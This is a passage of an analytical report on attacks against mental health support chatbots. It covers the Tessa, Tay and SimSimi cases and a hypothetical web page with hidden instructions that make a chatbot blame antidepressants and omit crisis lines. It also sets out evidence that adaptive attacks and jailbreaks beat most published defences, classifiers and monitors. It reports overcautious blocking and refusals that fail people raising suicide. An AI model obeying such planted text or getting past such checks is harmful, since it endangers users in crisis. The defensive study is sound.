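NEDA soon gave another explanation. The original Tessa could only choose from prepared replies, but in 2022 Cass had added a feature that used generative AI to write new ones. Thompson said that NEDA had not known about the change and would not have approved it. Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, said that NEDA's contract covered it. In a statement to Cheddar News for *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, NEDA described an arrangement with "zero opportunity for generative programming".

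The software change explains Maxwell's conversation better than an attack does. She asked ordinary questions, and a person who tricks a chatbot in their own conversation does not normally change what it tells someone else. Thompson did not explain to VentureBeat how the alleged attackers could have affected the replies Maxwell received. The surge seems to have come in the week that NPR, the American public radio network, reported that NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, so some of the extra visitors may just have been curious or angry.

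Complaints about Tessa had begun months earlier. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder organisation, sent screenshots in which Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" foods. Rauws said the advice came from Tessa's prepared text, not generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who had helped lead the original team, denied that the team had written it.

Sources also disagree about whether the original Tessa was rule-based. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that it never truly was, because it included a proprietary AI algorithm. In one exchange, a user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and Tessa encouraged them to keep recognising their great qualities.

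The Tessa case shows that a purpose-built chatbot can give exactly the wrong advice to the people it is meant to protect. The case does not establish that an attack caused the advice, or that anyone became ill after following it. An operator's first explanation also needs checking, because blaming an attack rather than a faulty upgrade makes the operator look like a victim.

### Public chatbots that users corrupted

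The evidence of deliberate manipulation is much better for Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had got it to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company apologised and attributed the failure to a coordinated attack by some users.

Tay is good evidence that strangers will work together to corrupt a chatbot, even for no obvious profit. But people did not use Tay for mental health support, and its abusive messages were public, so others quickly noticed them. Tay also learned from its users while they used it. Developers now usually keep a model's weights fixed during use, so one user's messages do not directly retrain the model that answers the next user.

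The misuse of SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot app, was closer to an attack on particular people. The app let any user teach it a reply to a chosen name or phrase. In 2017, school pupils typed in their own names and received abuse that other users had planted, according to the BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi*. In effect, the attackers poisoned the material that the chatbot consulted, and they needed no technical skill because they used the app's "teach" feature as designed.

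Liam Hackett, a campaigner, told the BBC that reading such messages could make someone paranoid, because the abuse did not come directly from a person and its source was almost impossible to trace. Police in County Down warned that messages could be abusive and explicit, and access to the app was suspended in the Republic of Ireland, according to the BBC's *SimSimi*.

SimSimi meets two of the four conditions, because outsiders interfered with it and changed what particular young people read. But the app was not a support tool, and campaigners' fears about its effects are weaker evidence than a documented injury. The later Grok incidents also involved changes to a live chatbot's instructions, but Grok is not a mental health product.

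### Who would want to manipulate a support chatbot?

In 2020, an extortionist who had stolen patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from the company and then from individual patients. Some of the therapy notes appeared online. The crime didn't involve a chatbot or manipulated advice. But a chatbot that people confide in for months may hold similar secrets, and Rehberger's spyware demonstration showed one way to steal them.

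Other threat actors set out to injure people. In March 2025, the FBI warned that activity by "764" and other violent online networks had increased sharply. Their members target children and people with conditions such as depression, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. They often begin by forming a trusting or romantic relationship, then use threats and blackmail to make victims harm themselves for an audience. Victims are typically between 10 and 17 years old. Members' motives include sexual gratification, status, a sense of belonging and creating chaos.

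The US Department of Justice says the FBI has identified more than 450 subjects tied to these networks in the United States. In June and July 2026, investigators from nine countries took part in an operation against online material from The Com, a violent extremist network. Europol (2026) estimates it led to the referral of 4,340 web addresses.

These warnings are strong evidence that some people want to drive vulnerable strangers to self-harm, but not that such people attack chatbots. The FBI's warning does not mention chatbots, and the networks' methods suggest why they might not target them. Messaging a victim directly lets an attacker build a relationship, adapt to the victim's replies and obtain images for blackmail, none of which a planted web page can do. A chatbot would therefore be a poor substitute for social media or in-game chat for someone who wants control or an audience.

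This is the best reason to think attacks on support conversations are rare, but it applies less to attackers who want something else. A seller of a herbal remedy can profit without knowing who bought it. A former partner whom the user has blocked everywhere else may still know the chatbot account's password, and can change a stored memory without sending a message. Bullies may prefer a chatbot because it hides who wrote the insult, as SimSimi did. These motives are plausible, but no confirmed attack on a support chatbot shows that anyone has acted on them.

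### From an altered answer to harm

Suppose someone gets false advice into the man's support app, telling him that his antidepressant is the cause of his insomnia and that he should stop taking it at once. He still has to read the advice, believe it, act on it and suffer as a result:

P(harm) = P(reads) × P(believes | reads) × P(acts | believes) × P(suffers | acts)

Here each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Nobody seems to have measured the whole sequence for a real support chatbot. Even a good estimate would overstate the attacker's effect, because some people in distress would come to harm anyway. The effect of the attack is the difference between two risks:

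P(harm | altered reply) − P(harm | ordinary reply)

The evidence on whether users would believe an altered reply is indirect. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, cites a 2025 survey of young Americans in which 42% talked to chatbots about their feelings and 42% said the chatbot felt human. Feeling that a chatbot is human doesn't mean a person would follow its medical advice. Most of the Essen patients who had used a chatbot in a crisis found it unhelpful, so distress does not make everyone accept what a chatbot tells them.

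There is better evidence that people disclose private information to chatbots. The volunteers in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues readily gave personal data to a malicious chatbot, though they had much less reason to confide than someone in distress. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* that Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Someone who could read such a conversation would learn far more about the user than a stranger usually knows. Several theoretical papers in the scoping review by Diel and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could exploit weaknesses users had shared. It is an inference that an outside attacker would do the same.

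A false statement stored in a chatbot's memory could become more harmful because the chatbot may repeat it night after night. The effect of weeks of such repetition on a person's mental health is unknown. Diel and colleagues describe one theory, "bidirectional belief amplification", in which a user's belief enters the chatbot's memory, the chatbot adapts to it, and the chatbot's agreement strengthens the belief. Most tests could not detect such an effect because they start each conversation with no history.

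An altered reply could also harm someone by delaying help. The man might decide not to call his brother or his doctor because the app had persuaded him that they were tired of him. The nearest real evidence is again Rottenberg's case. According to the Incident Database, her chat logs reportedly show that the chatbot gave supportive advice but did not alert anyone else. Her case shows that a person can tell a chatbot about a crisis while the people around them know nothing. It does not show that she would have told somebody without the chatbot, and no outsider is known to have interfered. The claim that an attacker could prolong such a silence is therefore also an inference.

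Researchers have barely begun to test these steps. A review by Diel and colleagues found 119 papers on chatbots and mental health harms, of which 32 discussed possible harms without collecting data. The review's list of 22 types of harm and most of its discussion of jailbreaking come from those 32 papers. The list includes manipulation by chatbots, poor data security and chatbots that go "rogue", but it has no separate type for an outsider who alters someone's conversation.

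Another 29 papers studied the use of chatbots for mental health support, and 18 of those tested replies to prepared scenarios. These tests show what a chatbot can write, but a real user might ignore it. Diel and colleagues conclude that the causal link between harmful replies and users' mental health "remains unresearched". The one survey in this group suggested that regular users rarely came across harmful content that affected their mental health. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which papers to include (κ = 0.44), mostly because they differed on how much discussion of harm a paper needed, so another team might have included a somewhat different number.

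### Suicide, psychosis, eating disorders and adolescence

Suicide is the most serious outcome in the public record, and the one journalists are most likely to report. *Mass Media Narratives* examined 71 news articles. Of the 61 with a clear outcome, 35 described a suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. Only four of the 71 explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation for what had happened. These figures describe news coverage, so they can't be used to estimate the risk to users or how often a manipulated reply would lead to a suicide attempt.

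Diel and colleagues found seven papers on chatbots and psychosis, six of them conceptual. In the seventh, chatbots tested with simulated users were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user hinted at it than when the user stated it openly. An attacker might therefore do more damage by planting a subtle suggestion than an obviously bizarre claim, though nobody has tested this on patients.

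Two larger studies involved real people. According to OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), researchers analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users and found that chatbots often reinforced delusional thinking. The messages can show in detail how a conversation goes wrong, but 19 people are too few to show how often it happens. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) describes a study of 54,000 Danish patients. According to the machine-written summary, chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. But unless researchers control who uses a chatbot, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot made patients worse or patients who were already getting worse turned to the chatbot.

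An attack on a chatbot user with psychosis could be hard to recognize. Diel and colleagues note that a person may come to believe that a chatbot is sending them special messages. If an outsider really had planted messages for that person, a complaint about it could sound like a symptom. A doctor or relative might reasonably look for a change in the person's illness before checking the app's memory.

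Harmful advice about eating disorders can look like ordinary health advice. Maxwell remarked that Tessa's weight loss tips might sound benign to most people. An attacker could therefore plant harmful advice that a general filter would not recognise as dangerous. Diel and colleagues also cite a study of patients' actual conversations with a chatbot, which found a risk of harmful replies about eating disorders. That is stronger evidence than a prepared scenario, but it concerns ordinary failures rather than attacks.

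The evidence of intent to harm users is clearest for adolescents. They are the main targets of the networks in the FBI's warning, and they were among those who read abuse planted on SimSimi. In the media review, 19 of 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. This difference may be due more to news coverage than to age, because a teenager's death is likely to be reported, while a teenager's hospital stay usually remains private.

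Diel and colleagues also cite a study that followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. If that holds more widely, an attack on a popular chatbot would reach a disproportionate number of anxious or depressed teenagers. A correlation between heavy chatbot use and poor mental health would also be weak evidence that the chatbot caused the problem.

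### How much can the lack of reports show?

An attack could easily harm someone without leading to a public report. For a report to appear, the user would have to realise something was wrong, or someone else would have to notice afterwards. An investigator would then need the full input to the model, not just the chat logs and screenshots on which most news reports rely. Somebody would also have to publish the finding, and there is little systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots.

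Suppose someone notices a problem in 20% of cases, an investigator traces 20% of those to an attack, and half of the traced cases become public. The chance that a case becomes public is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

If N cases have occurred and each independently has a 2% chance of becoming public, the probability that none does is 0.98ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5%, a conventional threshold in statistics, gives

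N = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148

Zero reports would therefore be compatible, at the 5% level, with about 150 cases. The answer depends heavily on the assumed chance of a report:

| Chance that a case becomes public | Number of cases compatible with zero reports |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 4 |
| 10% | about 28 |
| 2% | about 150 |
| 0.5% | about 600 |

These numbers are upper limits, and there may have been no cases at all. If each case has a 2% chance of being reported, 150 cases would all go unreported only about 5% of the time, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that there haven't been several hundred. But ten cases would all go unreported about 82% of the time, so the lack of reports is very weak evidence about whether there have been a few.

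The upper limit also depends on the assumption that cases are independent. If one well-hidden page harmed 100 people, all 100 might miss the attack for the same reason, and the true limit would be higher. But several people who received the same strange advice might tell each other about it, and an investigator could still find the page. So a large campaign is probably more likely to become public than a single false memory planted by a partner. The partner's attack would have one victim, who may have no reason to suspect it, so its chance of becoming public may be far below 2%.

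## Which defences work, and what do they cost users in distress?

Nobody has shown that a safeguard stopped an attack from harming a user of a support chatbot, because nobody has publicly confirmed such an attack. The evidence on defences comes mostly from laboratories, and the results depend on how hard testers try to break them. A developer can build a defence that stops a few hundred known attacks and report that almost none succeed, but a real attacker who is blocked tries something else.

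### What happens when attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their software proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

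| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
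| | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

The conditions favoured the attacker, because Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power and their software had access to each filter's confidence scores. A stranger who plants a web page gets no such feedback from a victim's conversation, although they could test attacks on their own account with the same app. A person in crisis who rewords a refused question once or twice is much less likely to get past a filter than a search program is, so a filter that fails in the table might well stop them. Nasr and colleagues also consider filters useful against unsophisticated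 attacks.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks beat all eight defences against indirect prompt injection more than half the time. The paper argues that the defences that last rely on something an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from.

### Training models to refuse and to rank instructions

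Developers train models to refuse harmful requests as a defence against jailbreaks. To defend against prompt injection, they also train models to give the most weight to the system prompt, less to the user's messages and the least to retrieved text. The best commercial models do far better than the research defences in the table. GPT-6 Astra withstood almost all the injections in OpenAI's own test and most of those in Gray Swan's fixed set, though attacks developed specifically against Astra might succeed more often.

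Ranking text by its source has a weakness that more training may not fix. In most of Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks on trained defences, their software wrote text that imitated a system prompt, so the model ranked it too highly. Even correct ranking would not protect against text that a malicious browser extension had inserted into the user's own message.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. A second language model, which learned from each failure, was used to extract secrets from the target's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but revealed them too.

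One defence, in which ordinary program code checked each reply before delivery, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. By the usual rule for zero events, the true leak rate is probably below 3 in 15,000, or 0.02%. This is about the strongest result against an adaptive attacker in the recent literature, but the code needs something definite to look for. Similar code could make sure that a crisis message contains the right telephone number, but it couldn't tell whether a fluent paragraph about antidepressants was true.

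### Filters before and after the model

Anthropic's classifiers are the best documented commercial filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company trains them. Staff write a "constitution" that lists categories of permitted and forbidden content, and a language model generates many training examples from it. The original system had one classifier that read the user's message and another that read the reply as the model wrote it.

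Testers later got past both by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model disguise its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built a classifier that examines the reply together with the message that prompted it, because a disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the request for a disguise. To limit the computing power needed, they added a first check that uses very little. It monitors the protected model's internal activity and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

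Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably stronger, but the testing doesn't firmly establish that.

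Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and also beat GPT-5's input classifier.

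Checks on internal activity can also fail when attackers have the model's weights. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites experiments in which attackers used the weights to find harmful requests whose internal activity looked harmless. In another experiment it cites, three changes to an existing attack raised its success rate against Circuit Breakers to 100%. Outsiders can't use Claude's weights this way, because Anthropic keeps them secret. An operator who builds a support app on an open-weight model doesn't have that protection.

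A newer design has done better, at least in its developers' tests. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that compares each message with a store of known jailbreaks and runs other checks on it. When the researchers replaced words in the jailbreaks with synonyms, the comparison missed more of them, but the guard as a whole caught a larger share. Rewording may have spoiled features that made the jailbreaks work or that the other checks could detect. The attack targeted only one part of the guard, so this was an easier test than the one Nasr and colleagues set.

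Anthropic trained and tested these classifiers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results may not carry over to suicide and self-harm, where far more of the messages are innocent.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a million messages include 100 attacks. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will catch 99 attacks and flag 9,999 harmless messages. The share of flagged messages that are attacks is

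99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

Adding another filter can make this better or worse, depending on how the operator connects them. If the two make independent mistakes, the results are:

| Arrangement | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless messages flagged, of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 99 | 9,999 |
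| Two filters, either can block | 99.99 | 19,898 |
| Two filters, both must agree | 98.01 | 100 |

Real mistakes are not independent, because an attacker looks for wording that fools both filters, and a song lyric about dying may set off both. But the table shows why designers often start with a sensitive filter that takes little compute and let a more careful one decide. Anthropic's system works roughly like this. Cunningham and colleagues ran it silently on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. They compare this with 0.38% for the original classifiers, but their own rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design.

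A self-harm filter can have a low overall false alarm rate and a much higher one on messages about self-harm, where it makes most of its mistakes. If 10,000 of the million messages mention suicide, a filter with 9,999 false alarms could be blocking nearly everyone who raises the subject, even though its overall false alarm rate is 1%.

When a defence blocks a message, an attacker can easily try again a hundred times, but somebody who has just found the courage to write about suicide may close the app.

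### What a refusal or failed referral means in a crisis

Users whose messages are blocked usually get a refusal or a standard notice with a helpline number. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, give the example of a depressed person who says they feel hopeless. If the chatbot replies only with a list of resources, the person can't explore the thought, which is much of what they came for. This is a clinical argument, and the study did not measure what happened to people who received such a reply.

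Defences can also make chatbots less helpful to the relatives and friends of people in distress. Stamatis and colleagues asked Ash and three GPT-5 models five questions that clinicians had rated low risk, including what to do about a friend who might be suicidal and where to find good resources online. The GPT-5 models answered directly 89% to 93% of the time, compared with 27% for Ash. An indirect answer could still have been useful, but someone worried about a friend needs to know what to do.

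*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the quality of crisis replies. The researchers, at Scale AI, tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation and specified what a good reply should contain. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%.

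The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmlessness but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. The best model met 74.6% of the calming criteria, so current technology can do much better than the median.

Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help, such as naming the right crisis service, in 35.3% of conversations. In 5.5% of the conversations with a missed step, or about 2% of all conversations with a fully recognised crisis, the chatbot never offered any way to reach a person. A test that counts refusals would not detect these omissions, because the model neither refused nor wrote anything harmful.

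These figures describe the text of the replies, and nobody knows how many real users would have called the number. A language model drafted most of the criteria, clinicians rewrote them, and three models scored the replies. The models' verdicts agreed somewhat better with those of individual clinicians (κ = 0.73) than the clinicians' verdicts agreed with one another (κ = 0.64). Scores also depended partly on reply length.

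Some referrals, such as OpenAI's feature for alerting a trusted contact, work only if the user has already set them up. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that OpenAI's feature is hard to find and that someone in crisis may struggle to set it up.

### Safe completion and answer-then-check

When a user asks for something dangerous, a chatbot can give a safe completion instead of blocking the request or complying with it. It withholds the dangerous content, acknowledges the user's distress and helps them reach someone who can support them. The operator doesn't have to decide whether the user is a patient or an attacker, because the reply gives an attacker nothing useful.

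Cao and colleagues trained small models to check a summary of their intended answer against written safety policies before replying, a method called answer-then-check. Of the 80,426 training examples, 524 concerned self-harm. The request was plain in 167 of these and disguised by a jailbreak in the other 357. To create replies to the disguised requests, the researchers gave a general model the plain version of each and asked for a supportive answer. They then paired that answer with the disguised request, so the trained model learned to respond to both versions in the same way.

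The test used 153 self-harm requests disguised with three jailbreak methods. Two judge models rated the trained models' replies above a flat refusal in 88% to 95% of comparisons, and above the replies of an untrained model with a filter in 70% to 83%. A flat refusal is a weak baseline. The judges came from the same two model families as the models under test, and no clinician compared the replies.

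The method also did well against jailbreaks in general. Across plain harmful requests and seven kinds of attack, the original Llama model gave safe replies 50% of the time. That rose to 90% after training on the examples, and to 99% after a version of the training that used reinforcement learning. The classifier that judged these replies had also supplied rewards during the reinforcement learning, which would tend to inflate the 99% figure, but two other evaluators put it at 98% or more. The model also answered more of the harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, up from 93% to 97%.

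The defence lowered the same Llama model's average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge from 61.9% to 57.6%. A Qwen model trained on the examples took about a third longer to answer mathematics questions, although the researchers offer a variant that skips the check for ordinary requests.

Several of the attacks adapted to the model's replies, but they were existing methods that nobody had redesigned to defeat the check. The check is also better suited to stopping jailbreaks than planted falsehoods. If a poisoned leaflet leads the model to an answer that sounds medically normal, the model may check its summary and find no policy violation.

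### Limits on what a chatbot can read, do and remember

An operator can also assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the chatbot can access. This is the main protection against indirect injection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so clever wording doesn't defeat it. For example, a chatbot that reads only approved leaflets never receives a stranger's web page. But it also can't look up whether the local clinic is open tonight, or find a helpline for a user who is abroad.

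Goh and colleagues recommend a gate between the model and any other system to check that the chatbot has permission for each action. They also recommend that a person approve any serious action. In their example, a hospital assistant can draft a change to a patient's medicines, but a clinician has to accept it before the record changes. These controls would do little for a support chatbot that can only talk.

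Checking the origin of a model and its training data is a defence against poisoning and backdoors. Goh and colleagues want developers to record where training data came from and how they filtered it. For hospital notes, the record would include the source system and dates. The hospital's security staff would verify these records, confirm who had modified the model and test it for backdoors, and a clinical committee would judge its reasoning. If a model passed every earlier check and then failed a late one, specialists would investigate, because this might be a sign of a sophisticated attack.

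Goh and colleagues recommend these defences but do not measure their effect. A check on origin should expose a tampered copy from a public site, but it would be much less useful against 250 poisoned web pages in an honest developer's training data, because the records would be accurate even though the data still contained those pages. The work could also be expensive enough to make a small company delay a product or use a large supplier's model instead.

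Memory controls have even less evidence behind them. Goh and colleagues advise keeping each user's memory separate, which protects users from one another but not from a partner who has access to their phone or a web page that plants a false note. An app could record the source of each note, ask before saving anything it learned from an outside page, and let old notes expire. These measures are inferred from how the attacks work, and nobody seems to have tested them on a support chatbot.

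Switching memory off would remove the problem, but it would also remove some protection. A chatbot without memory can't detect that a user's messages have grown darker over three months, or recall that the user agreed to call his brother on bad nights. Asking users to approve what is saved is awkward too, because someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts would have to decide whether the app should keep a record of them.

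### What purpose-built chatbots actually use

Designers of purpose-built chatbots can use all these layers, but few do. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed studies of 21 such systems from 11 countries. Twelve used fine-tuning and nine used prompt engineering (careful wording of the model's instructions). Both are similar to the defences that adaptive attacks beat most easily. Only a small group combined filters, risk classifiers and fixed rules.

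The generative version of Woebot had the most complete set of safeguards. If the man had typed his message about insomnia into it, a classifier would first have screened the message for inappropriate requests. Software would then have searched Woebot's library for suitable text and passed it, with his message and further safety instructions, to a fine-tuned model. Other classifiers would have checked the model's reply for hate, sexual violence and self-harm language before he saw it. No participant in the study received the model's unfiltered output.

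The first classifier can stop a crude jailbreak, the closed library keeps out web pages written by strangers, and the final check screens for harmful text whatever its cause. But a library leaflet containing false information could get past all three, because it would come from a trusted source and wouldn't need to contain any forbidden language.

Woebot's developers tested the system with up to 42 invented users and found no diagnoses, clinical advice or offensive language. In their trial, they recorded no serious harm and four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover. Both tests covered ordinary use. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe simulated users, expert ratings and checks of training data, but no test in which someone deliberately attacked one of the 21 systems. Woebot's resistance to a determined attacker is therefore unknown.

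Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash, which the review does not name, against published jailbreak scripts. They tested only its conversational model, not the separate classifier that runs in the app. The classifier's first stage flags anything that might indicate risk, and its second, a slower language model, confirms or rejects the flag. A confirmed risk triggers the crisis banner and puts Ash under closer monitoring for up to five turns.

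In the audit of real conversations, the classifier alone caught 85% of the risky ones, assuming that every conversation that both the judge and the classifier flagged contained a real risk. Ash itself gave crisis resources in nearly all the rest, so both layers failed in 3 of 536 cases, or about 0.6%. This is good evidence that layering helps against ordinary failures, but layering would not stop an attacker who found wording that misled both layers.

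There is also little evidence about the safety of purpose-built systems. Only two of the 21 studies reported formal monitoring of adverse events, and none defined the term. Five excluded people with suicidal thoughts, which was a sensible precaution in a trial but means the results provide the least evidence about the users most at risk. In one study, HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot without layered protection, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care.

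### Human review and automated monitors

A human reviewer can catch harm from any kind of attack if they see the reply and recognise the problem. Therabot, a chatbot fine-tuned on expert-written therapy transcripts, had the closest supervision in the review. Clinicians oversaw all its replies and stepped in 13 times to correct inappropriate output such as medical advice. Even a chatbot trained on carefully chosen material therefore needed supervision, though these corrections don't show how well the clinicians would have coped with an attacker.

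A clinician reviewing the chat would probably catch a bizarre planted instruction. A false note that a user's brother no longer speaks to him would be harder to spot, because the reply would look considerate and the reviewer wouldn't know the brother. Reviewers would need to see the retrieved documents and stored notes as well as the chat. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could check every message in a large service, and most of the systems they reviewed had no human monitoring. Review also means a stranger reads private conversations, which may make some people less frank.

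Automated monitors could pick out conversations for people to review. Szoke and colleagues built one called ASTRA, which uses a GPT-5 model to look for eight kinds of risk across a whole conversation. They had to replace Microsoft's standard content filter before the model could process descriptions of suicide. Clinicians wrote 100 artificial conversations to test ASTRA, and about half contained subtle signs of risk.

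ASTRA detected every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm and raised no false alarms about it, but there were so few cases that its true detection rate could be as low as 84%. It detected only 74% of the chatbot's inappropriate responses to self-harm. An attack on a chatbot would show up mainly in its replies, so a monitor like this might miss about a quarter of the most important cases, even if nobody tried to evade it. Clinicians also imagined the 100 conversations, and real ones may be harder.

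An operator who reviews conversations the next day can fix a poisoned document or a bad system prompt before it affects more people, but this doesn't help anyone who has already read a harmful reply.

### Would a scripted chatbot be safer?

Older support chatbots choose from replies that people wrote in advance, so a jailbreak can't make them compose directions for self-harm, and hidden instructions on a web page don't affect them. Olisaeloka and colleagues say designers could mostly manage the risks by checking the content carefully. Someone who can edit the script can still change what every user reads, and bullies did much the same through SimSimi's "teach" feature. A prepared reply can also be wrong for the person who receives it, as the early complaints about Tessa suggest.

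Scripted chatbots lack much of what makes generative ones attractive. A generative chatbot can respond to the details of a user's life, such as a divorce or a third bad night in one week. Reviews of older chatbots found modest benefits for depression and anxiety. Early research suggests that the warmth and flexibility of generative chatbots keep people engaged and may improve results, but Olisaeloka and colleagues call for trials that compare the two types directly. Until those trials exist, it is unknown how much benefit a designer gives up by choosing the safer, scripted kind.

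Some designers combine scripted content with a language model. Woebot and another app, Clare, use fixed exercises and let a language model write the conversation around them. An assistant described by Vossen and colleagues, one of the 21 systems in the review, uses ChatGPT for everyday support. When it detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it bypasses ChatGPT completely and gives scripted replies with crisis lines.

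Switching to prepared text when a detector picks up a topic such as suicide makes jailbreaks much less dangerous on that topic, as long as the detector works, though disguised wording could still get past it. But someone who has been talking easily for half an hour also gets prepared text as soon as they mention suicide. A version of Clare goes further, blocking the app after a safety concern and directing the user to crisis services. The chatbot can then do no more harm, but the person loses the conversation at the moment they disclose the danger, and their safety depends on whether they contact those services.

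## Who is legally responsible for preventing these attacks?

No single rule makes anyone responsible for protecting every support chatbot from attacks. Each company's legal duties depend mostly on where the user lives and what the app's maker claims the app is for.

Suppose the man with insomnia lives in the United States and uses a support app that his clinic recommended. A seller of herbal remedies publishes a page about sleep that contains hidden instructions for chatbots to blame antidepressants for insomnia, recommend the remedy and leave out crisis lines. The app retrieves the page and stores the instructions in memory. The man stops taking his antidepressants, and ten days later he tells the chatbot that he wants to die. The chatbot replies with sympathy and mentions the remedy again.

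The seller is the obvious wrongdoer but may be anonymous or abroad. Prosecutors could try charging the seller under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which covers knowingly sending a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. It is unclear whether a sentence on the seller's own web page would count. In 2023 Britain made it a crime to encourage serious self-harm, but the offence requires intent, and this seller only wanted to sell a remedy. The other candidates for legal responsibility are the model developer, the app maker and the clinic.

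### When a chatbot is a medical device

In the United States, an app maker's duties depend on whether the app is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) sets out the test. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease is not a device. FDA does not enforce its device requirements for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day".

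An app that promises to treat depression is therefore a medical device, while one that offers "support with stress" may not be, even if both run on the same model and give the same answers. Most mental health apps are marketed as wellness products that the FDA has never reviewed.

General-purpose assistants mostly fall outside the rules because their makers don't sell them as treatment. But when FDA determines a product's intended use, it can also consider whether the maker knows that people use the product for a purpose it doesn't advertise. OpenAI publishes estimates of how many of its users show signs of a crisis, so somebody could argue that it knows about such use. FDA does not appear to have taken that position.

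If the man's app is a device that needs FDA authorisation, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to it. Since 2023, the section has required makers of internet-connected devices to give FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, including a way for outsiders to report them. They must also maintain secure development processes, issue patches and list the software components they use. Non-binding draft guidance from FDA also covers threats specific to AI, including data poisoning and inputs crafted to deceive a model, according to National Law Review.

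| Party | If the app is a wellness product | If the app is an authorised device |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No FDA duty | No FDA duty for the finished app, unless it also makes the app |
| App maker | State chatbot laws and consumer protection law | Those laws, plus security duties and reports to FDA of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
| Clinic | Ordinary professional duty of care | The same, and some clinics must report deaths and serious injuries |
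| Attacker | Criminal and civil law | The same |

Device makers usually have 30 days to report after they learn of an event. Patients and doctors can report too, but don't have to. Nobody will report an event, though, unless they suspect the app was involved. The man's doctor might just record that he stopped his medicine and relapsed.

### What FDA's advisers discussed

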